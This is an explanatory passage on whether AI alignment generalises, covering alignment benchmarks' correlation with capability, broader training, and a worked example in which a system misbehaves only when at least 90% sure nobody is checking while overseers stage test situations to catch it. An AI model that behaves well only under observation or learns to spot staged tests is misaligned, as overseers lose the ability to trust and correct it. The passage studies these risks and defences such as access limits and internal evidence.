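Ren and colleagues are sceptical of the distinction between robust competence and robust alignment, and list it among the intuitive arguments they consider unreliable. They found that scores on two popular tests of whether a chatbot's answers match human preferences had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability. But a system that behaved well only under supervision could do very well on both tests, so these figures don't show that there is no real distinction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if dangerous exceptions persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

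The most direct way to make good conduct generalise is to teach it in a wider range of situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to training a network on forks with three and five tines, then testing it on forks with four. The new forks lie between familiar examples, but the network will recognise them reliably only if it has learned that a fork is something with tines and a handle. According to the article, broader training should help with alignment, but it is unclear how much. Broader training helped in CoinRun, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

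Broader training is less promising against a system that behaves well only because it thinks someone may be watching. Suppose such a system misbehaves only when it is at least 90% sure that nobody is checking. Its overseers could stage one in five of the situations that look unsupervised. If the system can't tell which are staged, it can never be more than 80% sure that nobody is checking, so it will behave well in all of them. This would take 250,000 staged situations for every million real ones, and it would stop working if the system learned to recognise the staged ones, as current models sometimes can.

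If a system reliably recognised staged situations, developers would need safeguards that don't depend on its behaviour, such as limits on what it can access, or evidence from its internal computation. Plaut lists studying models' internals as one way to work on safety without explicitly considering distribution shift.
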